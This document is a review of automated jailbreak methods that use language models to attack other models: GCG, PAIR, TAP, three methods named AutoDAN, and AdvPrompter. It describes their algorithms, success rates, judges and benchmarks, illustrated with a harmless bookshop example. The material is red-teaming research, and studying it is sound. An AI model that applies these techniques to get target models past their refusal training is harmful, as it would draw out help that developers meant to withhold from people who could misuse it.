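# Automated natural-language jailbreaks written by language models: PAIR, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and what they cost

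## Automated readable jailbreaks and how success is scored

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began writing them by hand, in ordinary language, soon after its release in November 2022. From 2023 on, researchers built programs in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, in prose that a person could have written. The best known are PAIR, the separate methods called AutoDAN, and AdvPrompter. Developers can use such programs for red teaming, attacking their own systems to find weak points before somebody else does. People who want the harmful answers can use them too.

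### Safety training and refusal

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and then train it on examples of how to follow instructions. Then, in safety training, they use human or AI judgements of the model's answers to adjust it until it declines certain requests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism and distinguish it from filters, which sit outside the model and screen its inputs and outputs.

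As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The assistant politely refuses when a customer asks for the name. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Here P is the plain question, and P′ might put it inside a story or claim a professional need for the answer. The attack succeeds if the assistant names the murderer. If the assistant summarises the first chapter instead, it has neither refused nor answered, and Wei and colleagues label such cases "unclear".

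Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why rewording a request can stop a model from refusing it. The first, competing objectives, is that training also rewards a model for obeying instructions and continuing text plausibly, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict with refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an odd format in which it never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of their test requests against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. One of the attacks made the model open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped complying, which is fair evidence that the attack worked because of competing objectives.

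The explanation is still in use but not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

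### Prompts written by people

The typical hand-written jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character free of its developer's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Most posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, and they tended to get longer as OpenAI updated its models.

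The five most effective prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days. But prompts stop working sooner once they become well known. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. A prompt that works on one model may also fail on another. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing site. It succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open model with light safety training, and 0% of the time on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

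The labour needed to write a jailbreak by hand is less clear than papers on automation tend to suggest. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, call the work non-trivial and creative. They asked 92 people to get one forbidden piece of writing out of GPT-3.5, and found that self-described novices often managed it, though experts did better and some novices failed at every attempt. Letting participants use ChatGPT as a helper made no statistically significant difference. The study covered only one request on one model, with unlimited tries. The case for automation rests on volume, because a developer who wants to test hundreds of requests on every new version of a model cannot recruit 92 people each time. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released a dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks, which gives some idea of how much effort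 human testing can take.

### GCG: automatic and unreadable

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took the human author out. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the request as it stands and adds a string of tokens after it, the suffix. The search for the suffix has a narrow aim, which is to make the model begin its answer with agreement. For the bookshop assistant the desired opening would be "Sure, here is the murderer's name". Once an answer has started that way, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. In symbols, with x for the request, s for the suffix and y* for the desired opening, GCG looks for the s that minimises

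$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s),$$

where p is the probability that the target model assigns to the opening.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a word by a small amount, as one can with the brightness of a pixel. GCG instead searches for better tokens by trying swaps. It starts with a filler suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments. At each position, it uses the gradient of the loss to quickly estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these, runs the target on each to get the true loss, and adopts the best. It repeats these steps 500 times by default, which takes roughly 256,000 evaluations of the target per request.

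Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 99% of the first 100 requests in their own test set against Vicuna-7B, and on 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's more heavily safety-trained model. They also optimised a single suffix over 25 requests at once, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests against Llama-2. The search mostly produces gibberish because the loss doesn't reward coherent text, and a simple filter for improbable text can catch it.

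### Language models as testers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already automated the work in a different way. One language model wrote test questions, a second, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answered them, and a trained classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions sampled from a one-line prompt drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. After the researchers trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. But the questions became less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the model had settled on one kind of question that worked.

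Perez and colleagues wanted questions in well-formed natural language because, unlike nonsense strings, these represent failures that real users may run into. Their set-up was not yet jailbreaking in the present sense, because the questions were not aimed at any particular forbidden request. Yu and colleagues later came closer by having a language model rework 766 prompts that had failed in their experiment with people, and 729 of the reworked prompts succeeded.

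By late 2023, GCG could produce jailbreaks without human labour, but they read badly compared with hand-written prompts. The readable automatic methods aim to generate fluent prompts using few enough resources to be run often. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a human-written seed prompt and evolves it. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a model in advance, which can then write a suffix in a second or two.

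### Access and judges

An attacker's options depend on what the target exposes. White-box access means having the model's weights, and therefore its gradients, which GCG needs. With grey-box access, as Paulus and colleagues use the term, the attacker sees only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. With black-box access, which is what a customer has, the attacker can only send text and read the text that comes back. An attacker can still use a white-box method against a black-box model by transfer, which means finding a prompt that works on one model and trying it on another. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, a second family of open models, and it succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2. They suspect that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT.

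PAIR made standard an arrangement with three parts, close to that of Perez and colleagues. An attacker model writes a prompt P, the target model returns an answer R, and a judge decides whether the answer counts. Chao and colleagues write the task as finding

$$P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \quad R \sim q_T(P),$$

where the last part means that R is a sample from the target's distribution of answers to P. The JailbreakBench version hands the judge the answer together with the original goal instead of the prompt. This is safer where the attacker has reworded the request so far that an answer can fit the new prompt and miss the old goal.

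The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, a language model with written instructions or, most crudely, a keyword rule. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the answer. This rule would count an irrelevant answer, such as a soup recipe from a bookshop assistant, as a success. The other kinds of judge also make mistakes.

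### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts a success. Mazeika and colleagues define it for one harmful behaviour y and N test prompts as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where f_T(x_i) is the target's answer to prompt x_i, cut off after T tokens, and c is 1 if the judge counts a success and 0 if not. The cut-off looks like a technicality. Mazeika and colleagues found that with keyword judges it alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%. They fixed it at 512 tokens, and JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

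ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It can be far higher than the success rate for a single attempt. If every attempt on every request had an independent 20% chance, ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of requests. If instead a fifth of the requests always worked and the rest never did, ASR@10 would stay at 20%. Real attacks fall somewhere between. Zou and colleagues tried four suffixes on each request to GPT-4 and counted a success if any worked, which gave 46.9%, against 34.5% for the best single suffix. They reported 66% for Google's PaLM-2 by the same rule, but they also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. That allowed up to 32 chances per request, compared with four for GPT-4, so we can't tell from these figures which model was weaker.

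A method that searches until it succeeds raises the same problem. PAIR can call the target up to 90 times for one request, so its reported success rate is closer to an ASR@90 than to the chance that any one of its prompts will work.

### Measuring readability

Researchers usually stand in for readability with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to some language model. For a text of n tokens,

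$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

In a made-up example where each word is one token, a language model assigns the words of "The baker sold bread" probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, each given the words before it. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 4.61, 2.30 and 0.69, and their mean is 2.30. The perplexity is exp(2.30), or about 10, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. If the same words appear in the order "Bread the sold baker", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the perplexity is 1,000.

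Measured perplexities differ by about as much. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 23 for a hand-written DAN prompt and an average of 1,532 for GCG's prompts against Vicuna. Such numbers are comparable only when they are calculated with the same model. Low perplexity shows that a text is predictable, but not necessarily that it makes sense to a reader.

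### The request sets

Most of the figures in this field come from three collections of harmful requests. AdvBench, which came with GCG, has 500 harmful instructions as Zou and colleagues describe it, but the set Liu and colleagues used has 520. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text only and 110 involving an image. Some of the text behaviours ask for copyrighted material or come with a page of context. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest from earlier sets. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to identify models that refuse too much.

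An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the choice of requests and judge than on the attack itself. GCG's inventors reported a 56% success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench requests. Liu and colleagues got 45% when they ran GCG for twice as many steps on all 520 requests and used a keyword judge. On JailbreakBench, GCG's success rate was 3%. Chao and colleagues, who built that benchmark, attribute GCG's lower scores there mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

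## PAIR and TAP: attacker models that are prompted

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is a black-box method that needs no training. Its attacker is an ordinary chat model that follows written instructions. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which a con artist talks people into giving away something they should protect. TAP came two months later and uses the same kind of attacker, but searches more selectively.

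### How PAIR works

The attacker's instructions contain the forbidden request, a format for its replies, and a few human-written examples of jailbreak prompts with explanations of why they might work. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of these instructions, one built on role-play, one on logical argument and one on appeals to authority. In each round the attacker writes a short assessment of its previous attempt and then a new prompt. The target answers the prompt, and the judge gives the answer a score S, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. PAIR stops at a 1. After a 0 it adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker's conversation history, C, and starts another round. In symbols, one round is

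$$P \sim q_A(C), \quad R \sim q_T(P), \quad S = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R), \quad C \leftarrow C + [P,R,S],$$

where q_A and q_T are the distributions from which the attacker and the target sample their text. The attacker's output depends on the whole history, but the target's depends only on the latest prompt. The target therefore has no record of earlier attempts that might make it more cautious, and a prompt that succeeds does so as a single message, which anybody could send again.

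Suppose the target is the bookshop assistant that must not name the murderer. In the first round, the attacker writes a message from a supposed reviewer who needs the ending to check an article. The assistant declines and offers a summary of the opening chapters, so the judge gives a 0. In the second round, the attacker receives the first prompt, the reply and the score. It writes an assessment saying that the professional excuse made no difference, then a new prompt asking for a short scene in which a teacher explains to a class how the clues fit together. The assistant writes the scene, and the teacher names the murderer. The judge gives a 1, and PAIR returns the second prompt. If the teacher had discussed the clues without naming the murderer, a good judge would have given another 0, and a third round would have followed.

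PAIR runs many such conversations, or streams, in parallel. The number of streams, N, is its breadth, and the maximum number of rounds in each, K, is its depth, so it makes at most N × K target calls (answers from the target) per request. A large K suits requests that need repeated rewording, while a large N suits a shallow search over many openings. Chao and colleagues used N = 30 and K = 3, for at most 90 target calls, and spread the three versions of the instructions over the streams. They chose a shallow search because most of their successes came early.

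### Results on 100 requests

The main experiment used the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that Chao and colleagues chose because it produced few false alarms. They sampled the attacker's text with a lot of randomness to get varied prompts, and made the targets as deterministic as they could. All seven targets date from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, so the results are now out of date.

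| Target | PAIR's ASR | Target calls per success | ASR of prompts transferred from GPT-4 | ASR of prompts transferred from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 71% | – |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

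GCG, with far more evaluations of the target, succeeded on 56% of the same requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2. Ten popular hand-written templates averaged 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini-Pro and 3% on GPT-4, and never worked on Llama-2 or the Claude models. The comparison with the templates favors PAIR, because each template had one try at a request, while PAIR had up to 90, all tailored to that request. Even so, PAIR had little or no success against the three targets with the most thorough safety training. Chao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that attacking such models may require more human work on the attacker's instructions.

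The paper's title refers to jailbreaking in twenty queries, but on JailbreakBench only two of the seven targets averaged fewer than twenty. The title better fits an additional experiment on 50 AdvBench requests. With Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4 at an average of 16.6 target calls per success, 60% to GPT-3.5 at 15.6 and 72% to Gemini-Pro at 14.6. Both sets of averages leave out the calls PAIR made on requests where it failed, so the true number of calls per success is higher.

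For the JailbreakBench paper, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on four of these models with a different judge, the general-purpose language model Llama-3-70B, and described PAIR's success as high only on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The 48% for GPT-4 therefore seems less reliable than the 88% for Vicuna.

### Transfer

Prompts that PAIR found against GPT-4 often worked on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro too. Those it found against Vicuna, the weakest target, worked less often on other models. GCG's suffixes, also found on Vicuna, worked on GPT-3.5 57% of the time, slightly more often than PAIR's prompts, but only 4% of the time on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer well because they work through their meaning, and so exploit weaknesses that models trained on similar data share.

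Selection probably also raises the transfer figure, which covers only the requests that PAIR had already solved on GPT-4. These are likely to be the easier ones, which could explain why the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 did better on GPT-3.5 (65%) than PAIR did when it attacked GPT-3.5 directly (51%). Transfer didn't work well on the models that had resisted PAIR's direct attacks.

### Changing one part at a time

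Chao and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its effect, with Vicuna as the target throughout. The success rate clearly depended on the attacker model. It was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna, which needed twice as many calls per success, and only 69% with GPT-3.5, although the paper lists GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it worse at writing jailbreaks, and that its replies were harder to keep in the required format. Attacker models have become far stronger since then, so the ranking of these three is now less important than the finding that a larger attacker isn't necessarily better.

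Removing the human-written examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Removing the self-assessment before each new prompt lowered it from 93% to 87%. In the main experiment, however, the success rate was 88% rather than 93% for what appears to be the same set-up, Mixtral against Vicuna on the same requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), the doctoral thesis of one of PAIR's inventors, reprints both figures without explaining the difference. It may be due to chance, since the attacker samples its prompts at random.

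If two runs of the same method can differ by five points, a six-point fall is weak evidence that the self-assessment helps. If two such success rates are treated as independent samples of 100 requests, the standard error of their difference is four to five points. The loss from removing the examples is well outside that range if the baseline is 93%, and still about two standard errors if it is 88%. PAIR runs automatically, but a good part of its success comes from jailbreaks that people wrote beforehand.

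The three versions of the instructions performed very differently. Role-play alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks against Vicuna, and appeals to authority usually did worst. But in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, and appeals to authority did best on both of their targets. On Mistral-7B, they reached 69% after three rounds, against 53% for role-play. The best style of persuasion seems to depend on the models involved, which is a good reason to use all three.

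### Refinement or repeated sampling?

PAIR is named for refinement, but it also tries many prompts, and it isn't obvious which contributes more to its success. Chao and colleagues ran streams to a depth of 12 and found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round, with diminishing returns after that. At depths above 50, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop. In the first round, PAIR draws thirty samples from three sets of instructions and the attacker hasn't yet seen an answer, so refinement can't explain any success there.

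In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested recent Anthropic models with PAIR and TAP and reports that successes still usually came within the first one or two refinement steps, although PAIR was allowed up to 12 rounds.

PAIR stops working on a request as soon as it succeeds, so later rounds include only the harder requests. Early successes therefore don't prove that refinement is useless. A fair test would compare fresh first prompts with refined ones on the same requests, using the same number of target calls for each.

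Maple and colleagues' results, from a single stream run on 100 HarmBench requests, allow a small version of this test. Against Mistral-7B, one first-round prompt from each of the three sets of instructions (three calls in total) succeeded on 48% of requests. Three rounds with a single set of instructions (at most three calls) succeeded on 53%, 55% or 69%, depending on the set, so refinement did better on this target. Against Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, three fresh prompts succeeded on 66% of requests and three rounds on 61%, 64% or 75%, so the two approaches did about equally well.

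*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a contrary result on a larger scale in an appendix. Its attacker had ten turns and a record of its earlier failures, but repeating the first turn independently worked better than letting the attacker adapt. This attacker had to get past a monitor as well as the target, so its task was harder than PAIR's. Together, these experiments suggest that a round or two of feedback helps against some targets and that long chains are a poor use of calls. The setting of N = 30 and K = 3 therefore looks sensible.

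### What TAP adds

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, identified two kinds of waste in PAIR. Its streams all begin from the same conversation history, so many of the first prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts were also off topic, meaning they no longer asked for the forbidden information. With the bookshop assistant, the attacker might drift into asking how crime writers hide their clues, which the assistant can answer in full without giving away the ending. An off-topic prompt in the history also made the next prompt more likely to be off topic.

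Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, replaces PAIR's separate streams with a branching search. An evaluator model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, both checks the prompts and scores the answers. Each round has four steps:

1. For every prompt still in play, the attacker writes b new versions, using the history of that branch.
2. The evaluator checks whether each version still asks for the information in the original request. TAP discards those that don't, before they reach the target.
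3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If nothing has scored 10, TAP keeps the w prompts with the highest scores, along with their histories, and drops the rest.

Mehrotra and colleagues set b to 4, w to 10 and the maximum depth, d, to 10 rounds. The first round produces up to 4 prompts, the second up to 16 and each later one up to 40. The number of target calls can't exceed w × b × d = 400. PAIR is the special case in which b is 1 and nothing is pruned. Unlike PAIR's binary judge, TAP's scale from 1 to 10 separates flat refusals from nearly successful attempts. However, a version of TAP with binary scores did just as well on GPT-4 Turbo (86%, against 84% with the full scale).

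Pruning off-topic prompts reduces calls to the target, which matters most when the target is expensive or its owner watches for suspicious traffic. It doesn't save the attacker calls that produced the discarded prompts, and every check requires a call to the evaluator. Mehrotra and colleagues put the total cost at less than $3 per request for each commercial chat model they attacked except GPT-3.5, whose cost they don't list.

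### TAP's results against PAIR

The main comparison of PAIR and TAP used the 50 AdvBench requests that PAIR's inventors selected. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, and GPT-4 was also used for the final scoring. Mehrotra and colleagues then labelled the answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The call counts below are averages over all requests, including failures, so they aren't comparable with PAIR's own figures, which are per success.

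| Target | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, target calls | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, target calls | TAP, human judges | PAIR, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 | 76% | 58% |
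| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini-Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | 42% | 22% |

On most targets, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and made fewer calls to the target. The comparison is less clear on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP made twice as many calls as PAIR. Neither method had much success against Llama-2, where GCG succeeded on 54% of the same 50 requests. The PAIR baseline seems fair, because its 60% success rate on GPT-4 is close to the 62% that Chao and colleagues reported for these requests. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling and changes in the models over time.

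Human labels give a better measure of TAP's lead over PAIR than GPT-4's scores do. When GPT-4 both guides the search and judges the result, an answer it wrongly scores as a 10 stops the search and counts as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of zero. Yet their own labels raised PAIR's score on GPT-4 Turbo from 44% to 58%, which is hard to reconcile with a false negative rate of zero. With human labels, TAP's lead shrinks from 40 points to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo and from 30 to 14 on GPT-4. TAP still leads on all nine targets, though its two-point lead on Vicuna amounts to a single request.

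After developing the method, the researchers generated 123 new requests and repeated the experiment on seven of the targets. TAP succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4 and 85% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 60% and 52% for PAIR. This makes it unlikely that they had tuned TAP to the original 50. But the new requests are variations on AdvBench's, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of requests.

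TAP's prompts didn't transfer better than PAIR's. Of the 42 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4, compared with 18 of PAIR's 22. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model. The same selection effect probably raised PAIR's own transfer figures.

### Where TAP's advantage comes from

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP's two additions, branching and the off-topic check, by removing each in turn and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of target calls rose from 22.5 to 55.4. TAP keeps only ten prompts at the end of each round, and off-topic prompts can displace good ones because a harmless question may draw a helpful answer. Without branching, success fell to 48%, with an average of 33.1 calls.

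The version without branching makes far fewer calls in a single run, so the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. Even on requests where all 40 runs failed, they averaged fewer than two target calls each, presumably because a chain with only one prompt ends as soon as that prompt goes off topic. The experiment in effect compared a search that builds on its best attempts with one that keeps starting over, and the first did much better. This is stronger evidence than anything in PAIR's own ablations that refinement helps, provided the search can choose which attempts to refine.

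That choice depends on a good evaluator. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because GPT-3.5 often misclassified failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search after four or five calls. With Llama Guard, which scored answers but did no topic check, success was 26%. The attacker's instructions mattered much less. A simpler set without the detailed examples still reached 82%, although it needed 35 calls instead of 22.5. Removing the examples from PAIR's instructions had lowered its success by 17 points, so TAP's search may make up for a less well-prepared attacker, though the two tests used different targets and attackers.

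Both methods remain in use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses PAIR to refine attack prompts that failed as first written. The researchers chose it as a moderately strong method that runs on a single graphics card.

TAP also outperformed PAIR in tests by other researchers. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used Mixtral as the attacker for both methods and compared them after ten target calls per request. TAP had the higher success rate in all 13 combinations of target and request set, and averaged 72.6% against PAIR's 58.8% on AdvBench requests to five open models. The two were almost level on those same requests when the answers were graded with StrongREJECT, a model that scores how much useful help an answer gives, with TAP averaging 0.725 and PAIR 0.716.

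## The three methods named AutoDAN

Two research groups gave the name AutoDAN to different attacks in 2023, and a third attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, followed in 2024. All three names allude to the DAN prompts, but the methods have little in common. Liu and colleagues (2023) use genetic search to evolve a hand-written jailbreak. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the target's gradients to write a suffix one token at a time. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an attacker model builds a library of persuasion strategies and looks them up when an attempt fails.

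| | Genetic AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Gradient-guided AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A hand-written jailbreak | None | None |
| Access to the target | Output probabilities (grey-box) | Weights and gradients (white-box) | Text answers (black-box) |
| Result | A long passage to go with the request | A suffix | A complete rewritten prompt |

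Xiaogeng Liu is the first author of the papers on both the genetic method and AutoDAN-Turbo, which makes the names even easier to mix up. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the genetic method's paper for AutoDAN-Turbo and lists the genetic method as black-box. HarmBench's results for "AutoDAN" are for the genetic method.

### Genetic search from a human seed

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and altering the better ones. Liu and colleagues start with one seed prompt, an existing DAN-style jailbreak, and have GPT-4 rewrite it into a population of variants with about the same length and meaning. Because the seed already works on some models, the algorithm has far less text to search than if it started with random words.

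The score of a prompt, its fitness, is the log-likelihood of an affirmative opening. With J for the prompt, x for the request and y* for the desired opening,

$$S(J) = \log p(y^* \mid J, x),$$

which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. Suppose that two prompts both fail to get the murderer's name out of the bookshop assistant. The probability that the assistant would have opened with "Sure, the murderer is" was 0.001 after the first prompt and 0.01 after the second, so their fitness scores are −6.9 and −4.6. A customer would see two polite refusals and have no way to rank the prompts. The algorithm can rank them, but only because it has the target's probabilities, including those for an opening that the target didn't produce.

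This makes the method grey-box. It doesn't use gradients, although Liu and colleagues call their setting white-box because they ran it on open models. It can't run on a model that returns only text, so attacks on such models have to use prompts transferred from another model.

The search alternates between words and sentences. In the word search, the algorithm scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to reduce the effect of chance. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The scores are rough, since a useless word scores well if it happens to appear in good prompts.

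After five rounds on words, the algorithm runs one on whole sentences. The best tenth of the prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm draws parents for the remaining places at random, with probability proportional to exp(S), which is the probability of the affirmative opening. In the bookshop example, the second prompt is therefore ten times as likely as the first to become a parent. Half of the time, a parent swaps sentences with another parent at up to five points, and about one time in a hundred GPT-4 rewrites the result.

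The search stops when the target's answer no longer begins with a phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 iterations. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of keyword rule to calculate their main success rates, although judging with GPT-4 gave broadly similar figures.

### Success rates and transfer

Liu and colleagues ran the search against three open models for each of AdvBench's 520 requests. The table shows the results and how well the prompts found on one model worked on the others. The first row is for the unmodified seed.

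| Prompts from | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, without any search | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| Search on Vicuna-7B | 97.7% | 70.6% | 6.3% |
| Search on Guanaco-7B | 73.7% | 98.5% | 6.3% |
| Search on Llama-2-7B | 72.9% | 73.1% | 60.8% |

The genetic search matched GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco, where both succeeded on 97% and 98% of requests respectively, and beat it by 15 points on Llama-2. The gap was larger when prompts made for one of these three models were tried on another, where GCG's suffixes worked on at most 14% of requests. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradients fit a suffix too closely to the model they were computed on, while changes to words and sentences exploit flaws that models share.

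The seed prompt is another possible explanation, at least for Vicuna and Guanaco. Before any search, it worked on about a third of the requests to each model, so every prompt derived from it started with an advantage that GCG's random-looking suffixes lacked. The model used in the search also made little difference, since prompts found using Guanaco and those found using Llama-2 worked almost equally well on Vicuna.

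On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the seed succeeded on only 0.4% of requests, while prompts evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 65.8% and those evolved on Vicuna on 70.8%, so a head start from the seed can't explain the result. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the prompts evolved on Llama-2 worked on just four of the 520 requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers poorly to GPT-4 and say its main purpose is to test models whose internals are available.

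The evolved prompts were also reusable. Liu and colleagues tried the prompt found for each request on the next twenty requests in the list. It succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna, 79% on Guanaco and 28% on Llama-2, compared with 31%, 35% and 13% for GCG. Most of an evolved prompt's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco therefore came from its general framing rather than its fit to a particular request.

### How much the seed contributes

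Liu and colleagues started with a basic genetic search and added one component at a time to measure how much each contributed. They ran each version on Llama-2-7B and then tried its prompts on GPT-3.5.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5, by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search, without the DAN seed | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| With the DAN seed | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| With rewriting by GPT-4 as well | 56.2% | 61.9% |
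| With the word search as well (the full method) | 60.8% | 65.8% |

The seed raises the success rate by about 14 points on Llama-2 and by almost as much on GPT-3.5. Alone, it succeeds only 2.3% of the time on Llama-2, so most of the success there depends on the search. Without GPT-4's rewriting, the genetic search falls slightly short of GCG's 45.4%. In a separate test on 100 requests, success fell from 51% to 33% when Liu and colleagues produced the initial variants by swapping in dictionary synonyms instead of using GPT-4. They found GPT-4's versions more fluent and sensible.

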